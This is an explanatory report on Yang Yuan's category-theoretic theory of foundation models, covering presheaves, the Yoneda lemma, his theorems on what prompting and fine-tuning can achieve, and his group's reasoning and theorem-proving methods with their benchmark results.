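# Yang Yuan's Zhihu writing on the theory of large language models

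## Who is Yang Yuan, and what does a reader need to follow his argument?

Yang Yuan (袁洋) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He uses category theory, the mathematics of objects and the relations between them, to work out what large AI models can and cannot do. He mainly studies foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then put to many uses. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. Most theory in this area concerns how much data a model needs, how reliably training finds a good solution, or what a network of a given size can express. Yuan assumes that data, training and network size don't limit the model, and asks which tasks it could then do.

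### Career and research programme

Yuan is an associate professor at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), according to his university page. He was born in Changzhou, earned his bachelor's degree at Peking University, and completed his doctorate at Cornell under the theoretical computer scientist Robert Kleinberg. He then spent a year at MIT as a postdoctoral researcher. His surname is Yuan, which comes first in Chinese. Some Tsinghua pages also write his name as "Yuan Yang" in English, so it is easy to mistake him for one of the many other people with that name.

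His research group's page, *Structural Intelligence* (IIIS, Tsinghua University), lists Yuan and the Turing Award winner Andrew Chi-Chih Yao as its two principal investigators. The group works on category theory, topos theory (the study of categories that behave enough like sets to carry their own logic) and their applications to AI. One of its papers shows that a common way of training image models amounts to spectral clustering, an older technique for sorting data into groups. Another is about getting models to write better mathematical proofs.

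The most important paper for what follows is *On the Power of Foundation Models* (Yuan, 2022), which Yuan wrote alone. In it, he asks whether a model with unlimited data, computing power and size could do everything. The machine-learning conference ICML published the paper in 2023. *学术科研简报*, a research bulletin from IIIS, Tsinghua University, lists it under 袁洋's group, which confirms that 袁洋 and Yang Yuan are the same person.

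By 2026 Yuan's stated priorities had changed, and he now puts AI for traditional Chinese medicine first. He wants to record how doctors reason in daily practice, help them with diagnosis and prescription, and eventually turn the medical theory itself into an algebraic system. He lists category theory second, as the tool for that last aim, and says it also describes the limits of foundation models. He also mentions current work on software generation and automated theorem proving. He expects the question of what a single model can do to matter less on its own as models improve. He also asks how to break a complex task into simple ones and assemble the solutions into a system that people can verify.

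Zhihu is a Chinese question-and-answer website similar to Quora. It opened in January 2011, mainly by invitation and for experts, and has since sought a mass audience. No post by Yuan on the site was accessible, so this report doesn't describe his account, its dates or its readers. The sources for his argument are instead his papers, the Tsinghua pages and another researcher's explanation of his work in Chinese.

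### Why he wants a theory

Yuan (2023) begins *A Categorical Framework of General Intelligence* with Alan Turing's 1950 question of whether machines can think, and attributes the lack of a direct answer to missing mathematical foundations. Jia Yiyang (贾伊阳), an assistant professor at Seikei University in Japan who works on computational complexity, explained the paper's argument for Chinese readers on the website of the Swarma Club, a complexity-science community.

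Jia says researchers seem to have agreed that foundation models are black boxes, which leaves experiment as the only way forward. Jia grants that the field progressed this way over the past decade, and that evolution produced intelligence in a similar way, but argues that experiment without theory may be inefficient and dangerous. It is inefficient because researchers rely on intuition and trial and error, and they measure progress by scores on particular tasks because they have no general understanding of intelligence to measure against. It is dangerous because nobody knows what the experiments will eventually produce, or how close that result is. Nobody could even say with confidence that general intelligence does not exist already, since there is no agreed way to check.

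Yuan had made a narrower version of the complaint the year before, that developers have no principled way to tell which of the many possible training exercises will prepare a model for a given use. They find out by running experiments, which he calls "both expensive and noisy". The research group at IIIS, Tsinghua University, says it wants to "use theory to guide AI, rather than merely using theory to explain AI".

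The argument from danger seems stronger than the argument from inefficiency, because it needs only the premise that people are building something they cannot yet assess. Even so, a theory of perfectly trained models may not help them assess an imperfect one. The argument from inefficiency is harder to judge because it compares what happened with what would have happened if theory had led the way, and Jia reports no estimate of the difference. Yuan promises only limited guidance in the 2022 paper. He writes that his framework will not produce better algorithms for supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled examples, and he leaves the details of optimisation to others. He does promise practical help with choosing the training exercise.

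### Pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of unlabelled data by practising a pretext task. This is an exercise whose answers are already in the data, such as predicting the next word of a sentence. A downstream task is anything a user later wants the model to do. Prompting means getting the model to do a downstream task only by choosing its input, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning means training the model further for a downstream task, usually on labelled examples.

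Yuan uses "fine-tuning" in a restricted sense. Engineers often fine-tune a large model by adjusting its own weights, but in his set-up the large model stays frozen and only a small network attached to it is trained.

### A category with two objects

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, also called morphisms. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z compose into an arrow from X to Z, and composing a chain of three arrows gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is composed first. Every object has an identity arrow to itself, and composing any arrow with an identity leaves that arrow unchanged. Hom(X, Y) is the set of all arrows from X to Y, which may be empty.

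A category can have two objects, *a* and *b*, and no arrows except the identities id(*a*) and id(*b*). Then Hom(*a*, *a*) contains only id(*a*), Hom(*b*, *b*) contains only id(*b*), and Hom(*a*, *b*) and Hom(*b*, *a*) are both empty. Mathematicians call a category like this discrete. It is just a set, since no arrow connects one object to another.

A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and composition. Yuan recasts supervised learning as the search for a functor from a category of inputs to a category of correct labels. Suppose *a* and *b* are photographs and the labels are "cat" and "dog", again with identity arrows only. There are four functors, one for each way of labelling the two photographs, and knowing that *a* shows a cat does not help a learner label *b*. Yuan cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that a learner who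 has seen at most half of such a set has a constant chance of a constant error rate, however large the set is.

If we now add one arrow, f, from *a* to *b*, perhaps to record that *b* is a cropped copy of *a*, a functor has to send f to an arrow between their labels. The only arrows among the labels are identities, so *a* and *b* must share a label, and labelling one photograph also determines the label of the other. Standard learning theory makes this kind of inference possible by restricting which functions the learner may consider. Yuan uses the arrows instead, and nearly everything he proves about foundation models depends on that substitution.

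### Presheaves and representability

A presheaf gives each object of a category a set, and gives each arrow from X to Y a map in the reverse direction, from the set at Y to the set at X. These maps must also respect identities and composition. In other words, a presheaf is a functor into the category of sets that reverses the arrows. Jia pictures an unfamiliar space that one can explore only by probing it with familiar objects. For each probe, the presheaf gives the set of all ways to fit that probe into the space.

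The earlier discrete example has no f. Its only arrows are identities, whose reverse maps do nothing, so a presheaf on it is a choice of any two sets, one for *a* and one for *b*.

Some presheaves come from the objects themselves. Hom(-, *a*) is the rule that takes an object X and returns Hom(X, *a*), the set of arrows from X into *a*. A presheaf is representable if it is the same, up to isomorphism, as Hom(-, Y) for some single object Y. Isomorphism means a reversible matching, which for presheaves on this category comes down to having the same number of elements at *a* and the same number at *b*. Here are the two presheaves that come from objects, with two others for comparison:

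| Presheaf | Set at *a* | Set at *b* | Representable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hom(-, *a*) | {id(*a*)} | empty | yes, by *a* |
| Hom(-, *b*) | empty | {id(*b*)} | yes, by *b* |
| T | {1} | {1} | no |
| U | {1, 2} | empty | no |

This category has infinitely many presheaves, but up to isomorphism only those in the first two rows are representable. T is not representable because no object has arrows from both *a* and *b*.

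T becomes representable once f is put back. Hom(*a*, *b*) now contains f, so Hom(-, *b*) has one element at *a* and one at *b*. The reverse map attached to f takes id(*b*) to f, because f followed by the identity is f. T has the same structure, so *b* represents it. Its two sets are the same as before, but the category has gained a relation. Yuan models a task as a presheaf, and his theorem on prompting depends on whether the task is representable, so the number of arrows pretraining supplies matters a good deal to him.

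### The Yoneda lemma

The remaining tool is the Yoneda lemma (米田引理 in Chinese), which Yuan calls "arguably the most important theorem in category theory". In its popular form, an object's relations to all other objects determine it up to isomorphism. The exact form concerns maps between presheaves, called natural transformations. Such a map consists of one function for each object, and these functions must be compatible with the reverse maps of both presheaves. According to the lemma, the maps from Hom(-, X) to any presheaf P correspond one to one with the elements of P(X), the set that P assigns to X.

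To prove this, suppose a map sends id(X) to some element p of P(X). Any arrow g from an object Z to X equals g followed by id(X), so by the agreement condition the map must send g to the result of applying P's reverse map for g to p. Choosing p therefore determines the whole map, and every choice of p gives a map that satisfies the condition.

We can check this with the table. A map from Hom(-, *a*) to U consists of a function from {id(*a*)} to {1, 2} and a function from the empty set to the empty set. There are two choices for the first function and one for the second, so there are two maps, the same as the number of elements U has at *a*.

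If P is itself Hom(-, Y), then by the lemma, maps from Hom(-, X) to Hom(-, Y) correspond one-to-one to arrows from X to Y. So the presheaves of two objects are enough to recover every arrow between them, and objects with isomorphic presheaves are isomorphic. In the discrete example, there is no arrow from *a* to *b*, and correspondingly no map from Hom(-, *a*) to Hom(-, *b*), since Hom(*a*, *b*) has no element to send id(*a*) to. The lemma is attractive for a theory of pretraining because a model has no direct access to the things its data describe, but it can learn many relations among pieces of data. By the lemma, a complete set of relations would be enough to determine an object up to isomorphism.

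The originals differ in notation, which can confuse readers. Jia explains the theory with Hom(-, Y), the arrows coming into an object, as this section does. In the current text of the 2022 paper, Yuan mostly uses Hom(X, -), the arrows going out. Reversing every arrow in the category turns one version into the other. In the discrete example, both versions give the same pairs of sets. When f is added, the object that represents the pair with one element at each object is *b* in the incoming version and *a* in the outgoing version.

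Yuan takes the arrows in his own categories from the pretext task. In his account of a language model, the objects are roughly the states the model can reach by reading a text, and there is an arrow from X to Y when appending words to X leads to Y. For example, there is an arrow from "the cat" to "the cat sat", but usually no arrow back.

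## What can a perfectly pretrained model do by prompting, and what does fine-tuning add?

Yuan argues that even a model with unlimited resources and no errors on its pretext task could solve only some tasks by prompting. The relations that the pretext task supplies determine which ones. In principle, fine-tuning removes this limit for any task that respects those relations. He also argues that a model can transfer structure from one kind of data to another, such as from text to images, and so produce pictures of things that appear in none of its training photographs.

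The latest version, from April 2026, has the same abstract that Yuan published in 2023, so the main claims are the same. However, Yuan thanks Haozhe Jiang for finding a bug in how he had applied the prompting theorem to large language models, and the latest version includes a separate theorem for language models.

### The ideal foundation model

By "foundation model" Yuan means the part of the network that turns an input X into a feature f(X), usually a list of numbers. He sets aside the final layer, which turns features into outputs, because it is usually simple. To get a category out of the model he needs a second function, k, which takes the features of two inputs and returns the set of arrows between them:

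Hom(X, Y) = k(f(X), f(Y))

We have to choose k before seeing any data. It may call f or run f backwards, but any knowledge of the data that k uses must come from f. A model is ideal if such a k recovers every Hom set of the category that best matches the pretext task.

In a language model's category, the single arrow from a text X to a continuation Y is labeled with the model's probability distribution over what comes after Y. Composing two arrows keeps the label of the later one. Contrastive methods train a model to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. In the category for these methods, there is exactly one arrow between any two inputs, the difference between their feature vectors, and composing arrows means adding these vectors.

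The relations in a pretext task may contradict one another, in which case no category contains them all. Yuan replies that in both cases the model induces a proper category at every step of training, even when its weights are random, and that training brings this category closer to the pretext task. He doesn't say how to measure the closeness, and he grants in a footnote that the same pretext task may lead to different categories because of randomness in training.

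### Which tasks a prompt can solve

A task T is a presheaf, and the model solves it if its output matches T(X) for every input X. Yuan proves that an ideal model can solve T by prompting if and only if T is representable, and that the best prompt is the object that represents T.

The proof starts from the Yoneda lemma, by which maps from Hom(-, X) to T correspond to the elements of T(X). Given T and the features of X, k would return the right answer. But a user can only supply a prompt P, which the model turns into Hom(-, P) before applying k. The answers are therefore right if Hom(-, P) is the same as T. If no object represents T, every prompt gives a presheaf different from T, and Yuan concludes that every prompt gives a wrong answer on some input.

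We can see this in the example with two objects, *a* and *b*, where the task T assigns one point to each:

| | On *a*, no arrow | On *b*, no arrow | On *a*, with f: *a* → *b* | On *b*, with f: *a* → *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt *a* | one point | empty | one point | empty |
| Prompt *b* | empty | one point | one point | one point |
| Task T | one point | one point | one point | one point |

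With no arrow between *a* and *b*, each prompt gets one input right and the other wrong. T is the disjoint union of Hom(-, *a*) and Hom(-, *b*), so a user could run both prompts and pool the answers, but that would happen outside the model. Once we add the arrow f, prompt *b* solves T by itself.

Language has cases like this too. *An enriched category theory of language* (Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2021) begins with a category in which each expression has an arrow to every expression that contains it. The paper models "red or blue" as the disjoint union of the arrows from "red" and the arrows from "blue". This union has one element at a text containing only one of the words and two at a text containing both. No single expression can represent it, because this category never has more than one arrow from one expression to another.

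Yuan's example of a weak pretext task is predicting how far an image has been rotated, which Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis proposed in 2018. In the resulting category, each image has arrows only to and from its own copies at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Yuan says that tasks such as classification or segmentation (dividing an image into regions) are clearly not representable in this category. The reason seems to be that a prompt here is an image, so it has arrows only to its own copies, while a classifier has to give an answer for every image.

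In practice, models trained on rotation do help with classification and segmentation. Yuan acknowledges this and explains that by "solving" a task he means giving the correct output on every input. His reply is consistent, but hardly any real image classifier would meet that standard, whatever its training method. So a developer can't use the result to judge whether rotation is a bad pretext task.

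The proof also has a gap, because two presheaves can have sets of the same size at every object and still differ in their reverse maps. For example, suppose a category has one object and four arrows, the four rotations. The presheaf that comes from the object has four elements, which the rotations permute. Another presheaf has four elements that the rotations leave fixed. This second presheaf isn't representable, but a model prompted with the object still returns a four-element set, which is all that Yuan's definition of solving requires. We could close the gap by requiring the answers to respect the reverse maps as well, but the theorem would then be close to a definition. The problem doesn't arise when there is at most one arrow from any object to another, as in the two-object example and in language models.

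Language models need separate treatment because the user sends the prompt and the input as one text. Yuan builds a new task, T_P, from the task T and a prompt P. On the text "P followed by X" the right answer is T(X), and on a text that doesn't begin with P the answer is empty. His theorem is that the model can solve T by prompting if and only if some prompt P makes T_P the same as f(P), which stands for what the model does after P. For example, let T be counting the words in X and let P be "repeat the following sentence:". On the input "hello", the right answer for T_P is "1", but a model that follows the prompt would write "hello", so this P doesn't work for counting.

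This theorem works only if we compare the labels on the arrows. Counting and repeating each give a set containing one distribution, and any two one-element sets are isomorphic as bare sets. The problem is worse in the contrastive category, where the arrow from X to Y and the arrow back add up to zero, which is the identity. All inputs are therefore isomorphic, including a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog. Everything the model has learned is in the vectors. Yuan says he omits the details of treating isomorphic things as equal because a deep network can easily learn to convert one into the other. That may be fair for fine-tuning, but prompting by definition involves no further learning.

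Some methods adjust the prompt directly in the model's feature space, so that it no longer corresponds to any words. Yuan accepts that these methods may get around the limit and solve tasks that aren't representable, depending on how much the feature space can express.

### What fine-tuning adds

According to Yuan's fine-tuning theorem, a frozen ideal model plus a second network can solve any task that is a functor from the pretext task's category to sets. He assumes enough labelled data and computing power, and a second network that learns its part perfectly. The proof uses Yoneda extension, the standard result that any functor F on a category extends to a functor on all the presheaves over it, and that the extension agrees with F on the presheaves that come from objects. So the frozen model turns an object X into its presheaf, the second network computes the extension, and the result is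 F(X).

In the abstract, he describes the frozen model as having the "minimum required power (up to symmetry)". This appears to mean that the model only has to get the Hom sets right, and that differences a reversible conversion can undo don't matter.

In the two-object example without an arrow, fine-tuning solves T easily, since the second network can send the features of both *a* and *b* to the same point. In a similar case that Yuan gives, fine-tuning can map every object in the rotation category to one output, which prompting can't do. But to tell a cat in *a* from a dog in *b*, the second network still needs labels for both photographs, since no arrow connects them. The theorem guarantees that the features keep all the information in the category, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning will need fewer labels than training from scratch.

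Yuan calls this result "a raw upper bound". Because people usually fine-tune with a small network, he presents it as a future possibility rather than as support for current practice. He also distinguishes it from the theory of over-parameterisation, which explains why a large enough network can reach very low error on its pretext task. Even if a network did contrastive pretraining perfectly on ImageNet, a standard image collection, we wouldn't know whether it could help with segmentation until someone tried. By his theorem, an ideal model's features contain everything in the category, but whether the category contains what segmentation needs depends on the pretext task.

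### Carrying structure from text to images

Yuan's third result concerns two categories, for instance one of descriptions and one of images. He assumes a full embedding of the first in the second, meaning that different descriptions go to different images and the arrows between two descriptions correspond exactly to the arrows between their images. He also assumes an ideal model of the descriptions and a learned map that sends the features of each description to the features of its image. The relations among descriptions then reappear among the image features. If we can also run the image model backwards, from features to images, we can recover the right image for every description.

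In the proof, a full embedding makes the category of descriptions an exact copy of part of the image category. We then use the Yoneda lemma to recover the arrows in that part from the image features, and the learned map to replace those features with ones computed from text.

Yuan uses this to explain how a model can draw an "avocado chair" when no such picture existed. He applies it to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and to DALL-E 2, which adds an image generator. Because millions of pictures fit "a photo of dog", he treats the objects of DALL-E 2's image category as probability distributions over images. He also extends the theorem to chains of categories. Developers have used such a chain to make CLIP multilingual, by connecting other languages to English and English to images.

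The explanation seems to assume most of what it should explain. It requires the learned map to be correct for every description, including "avocado chair", which never appeared in training. It should explain why a model that gets "avocado" and "chair" right separately would also get the combination right, but the theorem has no condition that would ensure this. The theorem does show that if the map is right for each object, it is also right for the relations between objects.

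Yuan has also worked on a more concrete theory of pretraining. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*, studied SimCLR, a standard contrastive method for images. They link each pair of images i and j with a weight π(i, j), the probability that the training procedure pairs them as altered copies. If Z(i) is the point where the model places image i, then SimCLR's training objective is equivalent to spectral clustering, which makes the sum of π(i, j)‖Z(i) − Z(j)‖² small, with an extra term that stops all the points from collapsing together. (HaoChen and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2021, but for a modified, seldom-used objective; *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) credits them with the result for the standard one.) The proof assumes that training uses all the images at once, whereas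 SimCLR uses batches of about 4,000. Tan and colleagues also used the theory to change how SimCLR measures similarity. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images, the best variant raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.7% after 200 passes through the data. Yuan's own part was to extend the theorem to CLIP, where the links run between images and captions. Many of these links may be isolated pairs of one image and one caption, and clustering gives no reason to group these pairs with one another. Tan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's encoders group them by using prior knowledge, which the avocado-chair theorem leaves out.

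### Does the idealisation assume too much?

Yuan assumes away most of what practitioners worry about. He replies that the infinite resources are "purely rhetoric" and that his proofs only need a model that does its pretext task perfectly. Someone could train such a model on 100,000 sentences. Its category would be poorer than human language, but the theorems would still apply to it. This makes the theory more realistic but somewhat narrower. If the objects are just those 100,000 sentences, a model that had memorised them could be ideal, and the theorems would not apply to any other sentence.

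Yuan also argues that the limit on prompting is "likely" to apply to real models. Developers use much the same architectures for every task, and by the no-free-lunch theorem a model without task-specific knowledge can't solve all tasks completely. His caution seems right, because a network may have useful biases that are absent from the pretext task, and he agrees that a specially designed network might do better.

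A more serious worry is that calling a task representable may only restate that a prompt works, rather than predict whether one will. A task is representable if some prompt gives the same answers as the task. This is almost explicit in the language-model theorem, since f(P) already describes what the model does after P. The theorem is informative when we can work out the category without testing the model, as we can for rotation, where we know all the arrows in advance. For a large language model, the arrows' labels are the model's own predictions, so the obvious way to find out whether a prompt works is to try it. Yuan doesn't address this objection directly.

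Bradley and colleagues replace the sets of arrows between expressions with probabilities, which next-word prediction produces. In their final category, a number between 0 and 1 gives the probability that one expression extends to another. Their illustrative values are 0.02 for "red" to "red firetruck", 0.00001 for "red" to "red idea", and 0 for "red" to "blue sky". Probabilities multiply along a chain of extensions, and a version of the Yoneda lemma still holds. Bradley and colleagues left open how to construct the probabilities. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) constructs them from a model's next-token predictions.

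Yuan calls the work of Bradley and colleagues perhaps the most relevant to his own. He first builds a similar category for language models, then drops it because a single number doesn't capture what the model can generate. He therefore labels each arrow with a whole distribution. Data can also be noisy, as when a photograph is too blurry to show a dog's breed. Yuan assumes that the underlying concepts are exact and that noise enters only when the system handles actual inputs and outputs.

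Unlike Yuan's version, the numerical one allows a prompt to succeed partially. Bradley and colleagues compare two presheaf-like functions by taking the smallest ratio of their values, capped at 1. Suppose the arrow from *a* to *b* has strength 0.9. Their arrows run outwards, so the prompt is *a*, and it gives 1 at *a* and 0.9 at *b*. T requires 1 at both, so the prompt matches T to degree 0.9. The degree would be 0 with no arrow and 1 with an arrow of strength 1. Bradley and colleagues propose their category as an account of meaning and don't develop it into a theory of prompting, but a graded test would suit real models better than a rule that counts one wrong answer as failure.

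Other mathematicians have kept the infinite limit and studied how real models approach it. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), Shu, Jia (Junxiong Jia of Xi'an Jiaotong University, not the Jia who explained Yuan's work) and colleagues define a performance function E(N, P, K) of the amount of data N, the number of parameters P and the number of training steps K. They say that intelligence emerges only if E approaches a limit as all three grow without bound. They then split the distance from the limit into three errors, which come from stopping training early, the model's finite size and finite data. The bound on the first error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and the other two bounds shrink as powers of model size and data size. These are scaling laws, the regular improvements that developers use to plan large training runs.

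This theory depends heavily on architecture, which Yuan ignores. The limit exists only if, from some layer onwards, no layer increases the distance between two inputs, and if the layers approach a fixed operation quickly enough. Shu and colleagues conclude that models built like GPT-2 have a limit and models built like GPT-1 don't. Their definition of emergence is unusual, since the word normally refers to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and a limit can exist without any sudden change. But developers can compare the theory's predicted rates with training runs, which they can't do with Yuan's theorems. However, E measures overall performance, so even with a complete account of how it converges, we wouldn't know which particular tasks a model could solve by prompting.

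## How does he account for reasoning?

If no single prompt solves a task, a user can split the task up, prompt the model for each part and combine the answers. Yuan returns to this idea throughout his work on reasoning. He formalized it using category theory in two papers from 2023, and his group has tested related methods on logic puzzles, school mathematics and formal proofs. Splitting problems up and checking the parts often helped, but it is less clear that category theory contributed much to the gains, at least before a paper of October 2026.

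### Concepts as limits

In *Succinct Representations for Concepts*, Yuan (2023) starts from the problem of chatbots giving false answers that look accurate. To be certain that a model understands what a dog is, we would have to test it on every possible task involving dogs. He proposes checking a decomposition of the concept instead.

The decomposition uses limits. A diagram is a selection of objects from a category, with some of the arrows between them. If the objects are sets, the limit is the set of all ways to pick one element from each set so that every arrow sends the element picked at its start to the element picked at its end. In other categories, the limit is an object such that an arrow into it amounts to a compatible family of arrows, one into each object in the diagram.

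A colimit works in the opposite direction and glues parts together along what they share. Yuan calls the two "projective" and "inductive" limits and compares them to learning by definition and learning by examples. He illustrates both with dynamic programming, a technique for designing algorithms. As a limit, it is the idea of breaking a problem into sub-problems and solving them recursively, while as a colimit it is the collection of its varieties, such as dynamic programming on arrays or on graphs.

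A decomposition is valid if doing a task on each part and combining the results is equivalent to doing the task on the whole. Yuan's main theorem is that a model precisely understands a concept if the decomposition is right at every level and the model already understands the basic concepts at the bottom. He suggests getting a decomposition by asking the model to define the concept or give typical examples. A person or a well-trained model can then check each level.

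This makes checking easier, but someone still has to judge whether each definition is equivalent to the concept. Yuan concedes that, within category theory, the link between limits and concepts seems "nothing more than a surprising tautology". But he argues that a model in training doesn't start with the limits, so agreement between the whole and its parts gives it something to learn from. The paper has no experiments.

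In his framework for general intelligence, Yuan applies the same idea to whole situations. Suppose a robot has to teach machine learning in a classroom to twenty students with a mathematics background. It could work out how to teach in this exact situation. Or it could work out separately how a robot should teach, how to teach mathematicians, how to teach machine learning and how to teach in a classroom, and then take the limit of the four answers. He shows that the two methods agree, because for a task T and a diagram α

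Hom(T, lim α) ≅ lim Hom(T, α).

This follows almost directly from the definition of a limit. The robot still needs the right diagram, including the arrows that show how one piece of advice constrains another. Yuan acknowledges that extracting the diagram is difficult, and he proposes taking its objects and arrows from the model's features.

### Solving a problem in a smaller category

Yuan describes mathematical modelling in similar terms. The model represents a real problem as a diagram, removes irrelevant properties and merges objects that are the same, which leaves a problem in pure mathematics. His example is a house of rabbits and chickens with 35 heads and 94 feet. If there are *a* rabbits and *b* chickens, the total can be written either as 35 heads plus 94 feet or as (*a* + *b*) heads plus (4*a* + 2*b*) feet. Equating the two expressions gives 12 rabbits and 23 chickens.

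In categorical terms, the solver maps the problem into a smaller, more abstract subcategory, solves it there and maps the answer back. We can see what the map has to respect in an even simpler problem: Alice was 12 in 2010, so how old is she now, in 2026? Ignoring birthdays, the parts are:

- The first statement gives her birth year, 2010 − 12 = 1998.
- The question gives a set of possible ages, say 0 to 120, with an arrow sending each age *x* to the birth year 2026 − *x*.
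- Both parts concern the same person, so they must lead to the same birth year.

The limit is the set of ages for which 2026 − *x* = 1998, and 28 is the only one.

An abstraction can safely drop Alice's name, job and anything else that doesn't affect the sum. But suppose it also collapses all birth years into a single point. If we solve the problem first and then apply the abstraction, we still get 28. If we apply the abstraction to the parts first, every age from 0 to 120 leads to the same point and so counts as a solution. A map preserves a limit if both orders give the same result, and this one doesn't, because it has lost the relation that connects the two sentences.

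To translate the answer back to the original problem, we also want the map to reflect limits. If 28 solves the abstract problem and "Alice is 28" translates to 28, then "Alice is 28" should solve the original. Yuan defines both properties, though he applies them to maps between text and images. We can use them to judge whether an abstraction is sound, but not to find one. This hardly matters for Alice's age, but in research mathematics finding the right abstraction may be most of the work.

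### Cumulative Reasoning and Meta Prompting

Yuan is a corresponding author of the group's first test of decomposition. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give a language model three roles:

1. A proposer suggests a new step from the premises and the steps accepted so far.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects the step. Accepted steps join a growing graph, and later steps can draw on any combination of them.
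3. A reporter decides when the graph contains enough to answer the question.

The same model usually plays all three roles with different prompts, though a Python interpreter can serve as the verifier. The main comparisons used GPT-4:

| Test | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Cumulative Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO-wiki, 534 logic problems | majority vote over 16 chains of reasoning | 85.02% | 87.45% |
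| The same test without 74 faulty problems | majority vote over 16 chains of reasoning | 96.09% | 98.04% |
| Game of 24, 100 puzzles | Tree of Thoughts, which searches a tree of partial solutions | 74% | 98% |
| MATH, 500 competition problems | chain of thought with complex worked examples | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| MATH, 500 problems, with Python | ToRA, which combines reasoning with code | 60.8% | 72.2% |

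In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. Cumulative Reasoning solved 98% of puzzles with five parallel branches, visiting about 15 states per puzzle compared with about 62 for Tree of Thoughts. With one branch, it still solved 84%.

The paper does predict an advantage, but it derives this from elementary probability. Suppose a problem has two steps and a model gets each right half the time. Two attempts at the whole problem give a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. If a reliable verifier lets us make two attempts at the first step, keep a correct result, and then make two attempts at the second, the chance is 56%. Zhang and colleagues prove the general inequality. They also conclude that Cumulative Reasoning does at least as well as Tree of Thoughts, assuming that extra verified steps never make the next step harder.

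The verifier does seem to matter most. With GPT-3.5-turbo on FOLIO-wiki, removing it lowered accuracy from 73.03% to 64.23%, slightly below the 64.61% for ordinary chain of thought. So on this test, decomposition without checking did not improve accuracy, and we can explain this without using limits or presheaves.

*Meta Prompting for AI Systems* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2023) uses category theory explicitly. A meta-prompt is a template without worked examples. The one for MATH instructs the model to begin with "Let's think step by step", set out its reasoning, put the final answer in a box and then state it. In categorical terms, meta-prompting is a functor from tasks to prompts, so if a task consists of one transformation followed by another, its prompt must be built from the corresponding prompt transformations in the same order.

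The group also automated template writing. One model proposes an edit to the prompt, a validator checks that the edit fits the required format, and the process repeats until it reaches a stopping rule. Another model then uses the finished prompt. The experiments used Qwen base models, which have had no additional training to follow instructions. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 46.3% on the full MATH test set of 5,000 problems, compared with 35.2% using chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school problems, it scored 83.5%, compared with 78.9%. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points on MATH and 3.5 on GSM8K.

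In the revised text, Zhang and colleagues state that the functor doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the prompt or answer correctly. The algebra of edits only ensures that grouping a sequence of edits differently doesn't change the resulting prompt. Category theory therefore described how templates fit together, and the experiments had to show whether the templates helped. The paper also reports 100% on 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles, but the model wrote one Python program that solved them all, so the result can't be compared with those of methods that make the model work through each puzzle.

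### Hierarchical Attention

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Attention Generates Better Proofs*, changed the training of the model instead of the prompt. Yuan and Yao are the corresponding authors. The method is for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It sorts the text of a theorem into five levels, from background context through cases, types and instances to the goal. Information may flow within a level or upwards, so the goal can draw on the context, but training penalises flow in the other direction:

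total loss = ordinary language-model loss + λ × flow penalty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is largest in the early layers and falls to zero at the last layer.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and compared it with LLMSTEP, an existing tool that suggests proof steps. With the largest search budget, their model proved 31.56% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 29.51% for LLMSTEP, and 15.25% of the ProofNet test problems, compared with 13.56%. The miniF2F gain is about five problems, and LLMSTEP did slightly better at several smaller budgets. The gain was larger without best-first search (27.87% compared with 23.36%).

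They also report proofs 23.81% shorter on miniF2F, but this figure covers only theorems for which both models found proofs and the lengths differed. These were only a handful, 8.11% of the theorems both models proved.

This is closer to the stated aim of IIIS at Tsinghua University, which is to use theory to guide AI, because an idea about structure came before the training method. However, the idea came from the layout of Lean proofs. We could describe the five levels as a category with arrows running upwards, but the group had no theorem about categories that predicted a gain of two points.

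### Limits in a working system

Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, make the most direct use of Yuan's theory and call their system a concrete implementation of his proposal about concepts. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that reveal neither their rules nor their goals. The system works in three stages:

1. A language model explores a game and writes its guesses about the rules as small Python programs. It must revise or withdraw any guess that a recorded move contradicts before it can continue.
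2. It organises the guesses into types of object and shared rules, using limits to split or combine descriptions and colimits to find what several rules have in common. Lean checks each change.
3. It writes the finished model in Lean and proves what a player can and can't achieve.

In one game, the first stage produced eleven guesses about four kinds of button. The second stage replaced them all with the single rule that every button just rearranges coloured tiles. On a test set, the new rule caught the 55 false moves that the old guesses had caught, and 21 more. It also made proofs shorter. For example, no button changes the number of tiles of each colour, so a level that needs a missing colour is impossible.

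The second stage seems to have helped with new situations too. In another game, the rules accepted 67–70% of valid moves on unseen screens before this stage and more than 99% afterwards. This is the best evidence that the categorical step helps, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of limits from the effect of tidying the code in other ways.

Pan and colleagues also built two impossible levels, each with a budget one unit below the minimum needed to win. In all six of its runs, the system produced a Lean proof that the level was impossible under the rules it had learned. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, working with coding tools, produced none in twelve runs. The comparison somewhat favours the new system because it has a Lean template and a procedure designed to produce such proofs.

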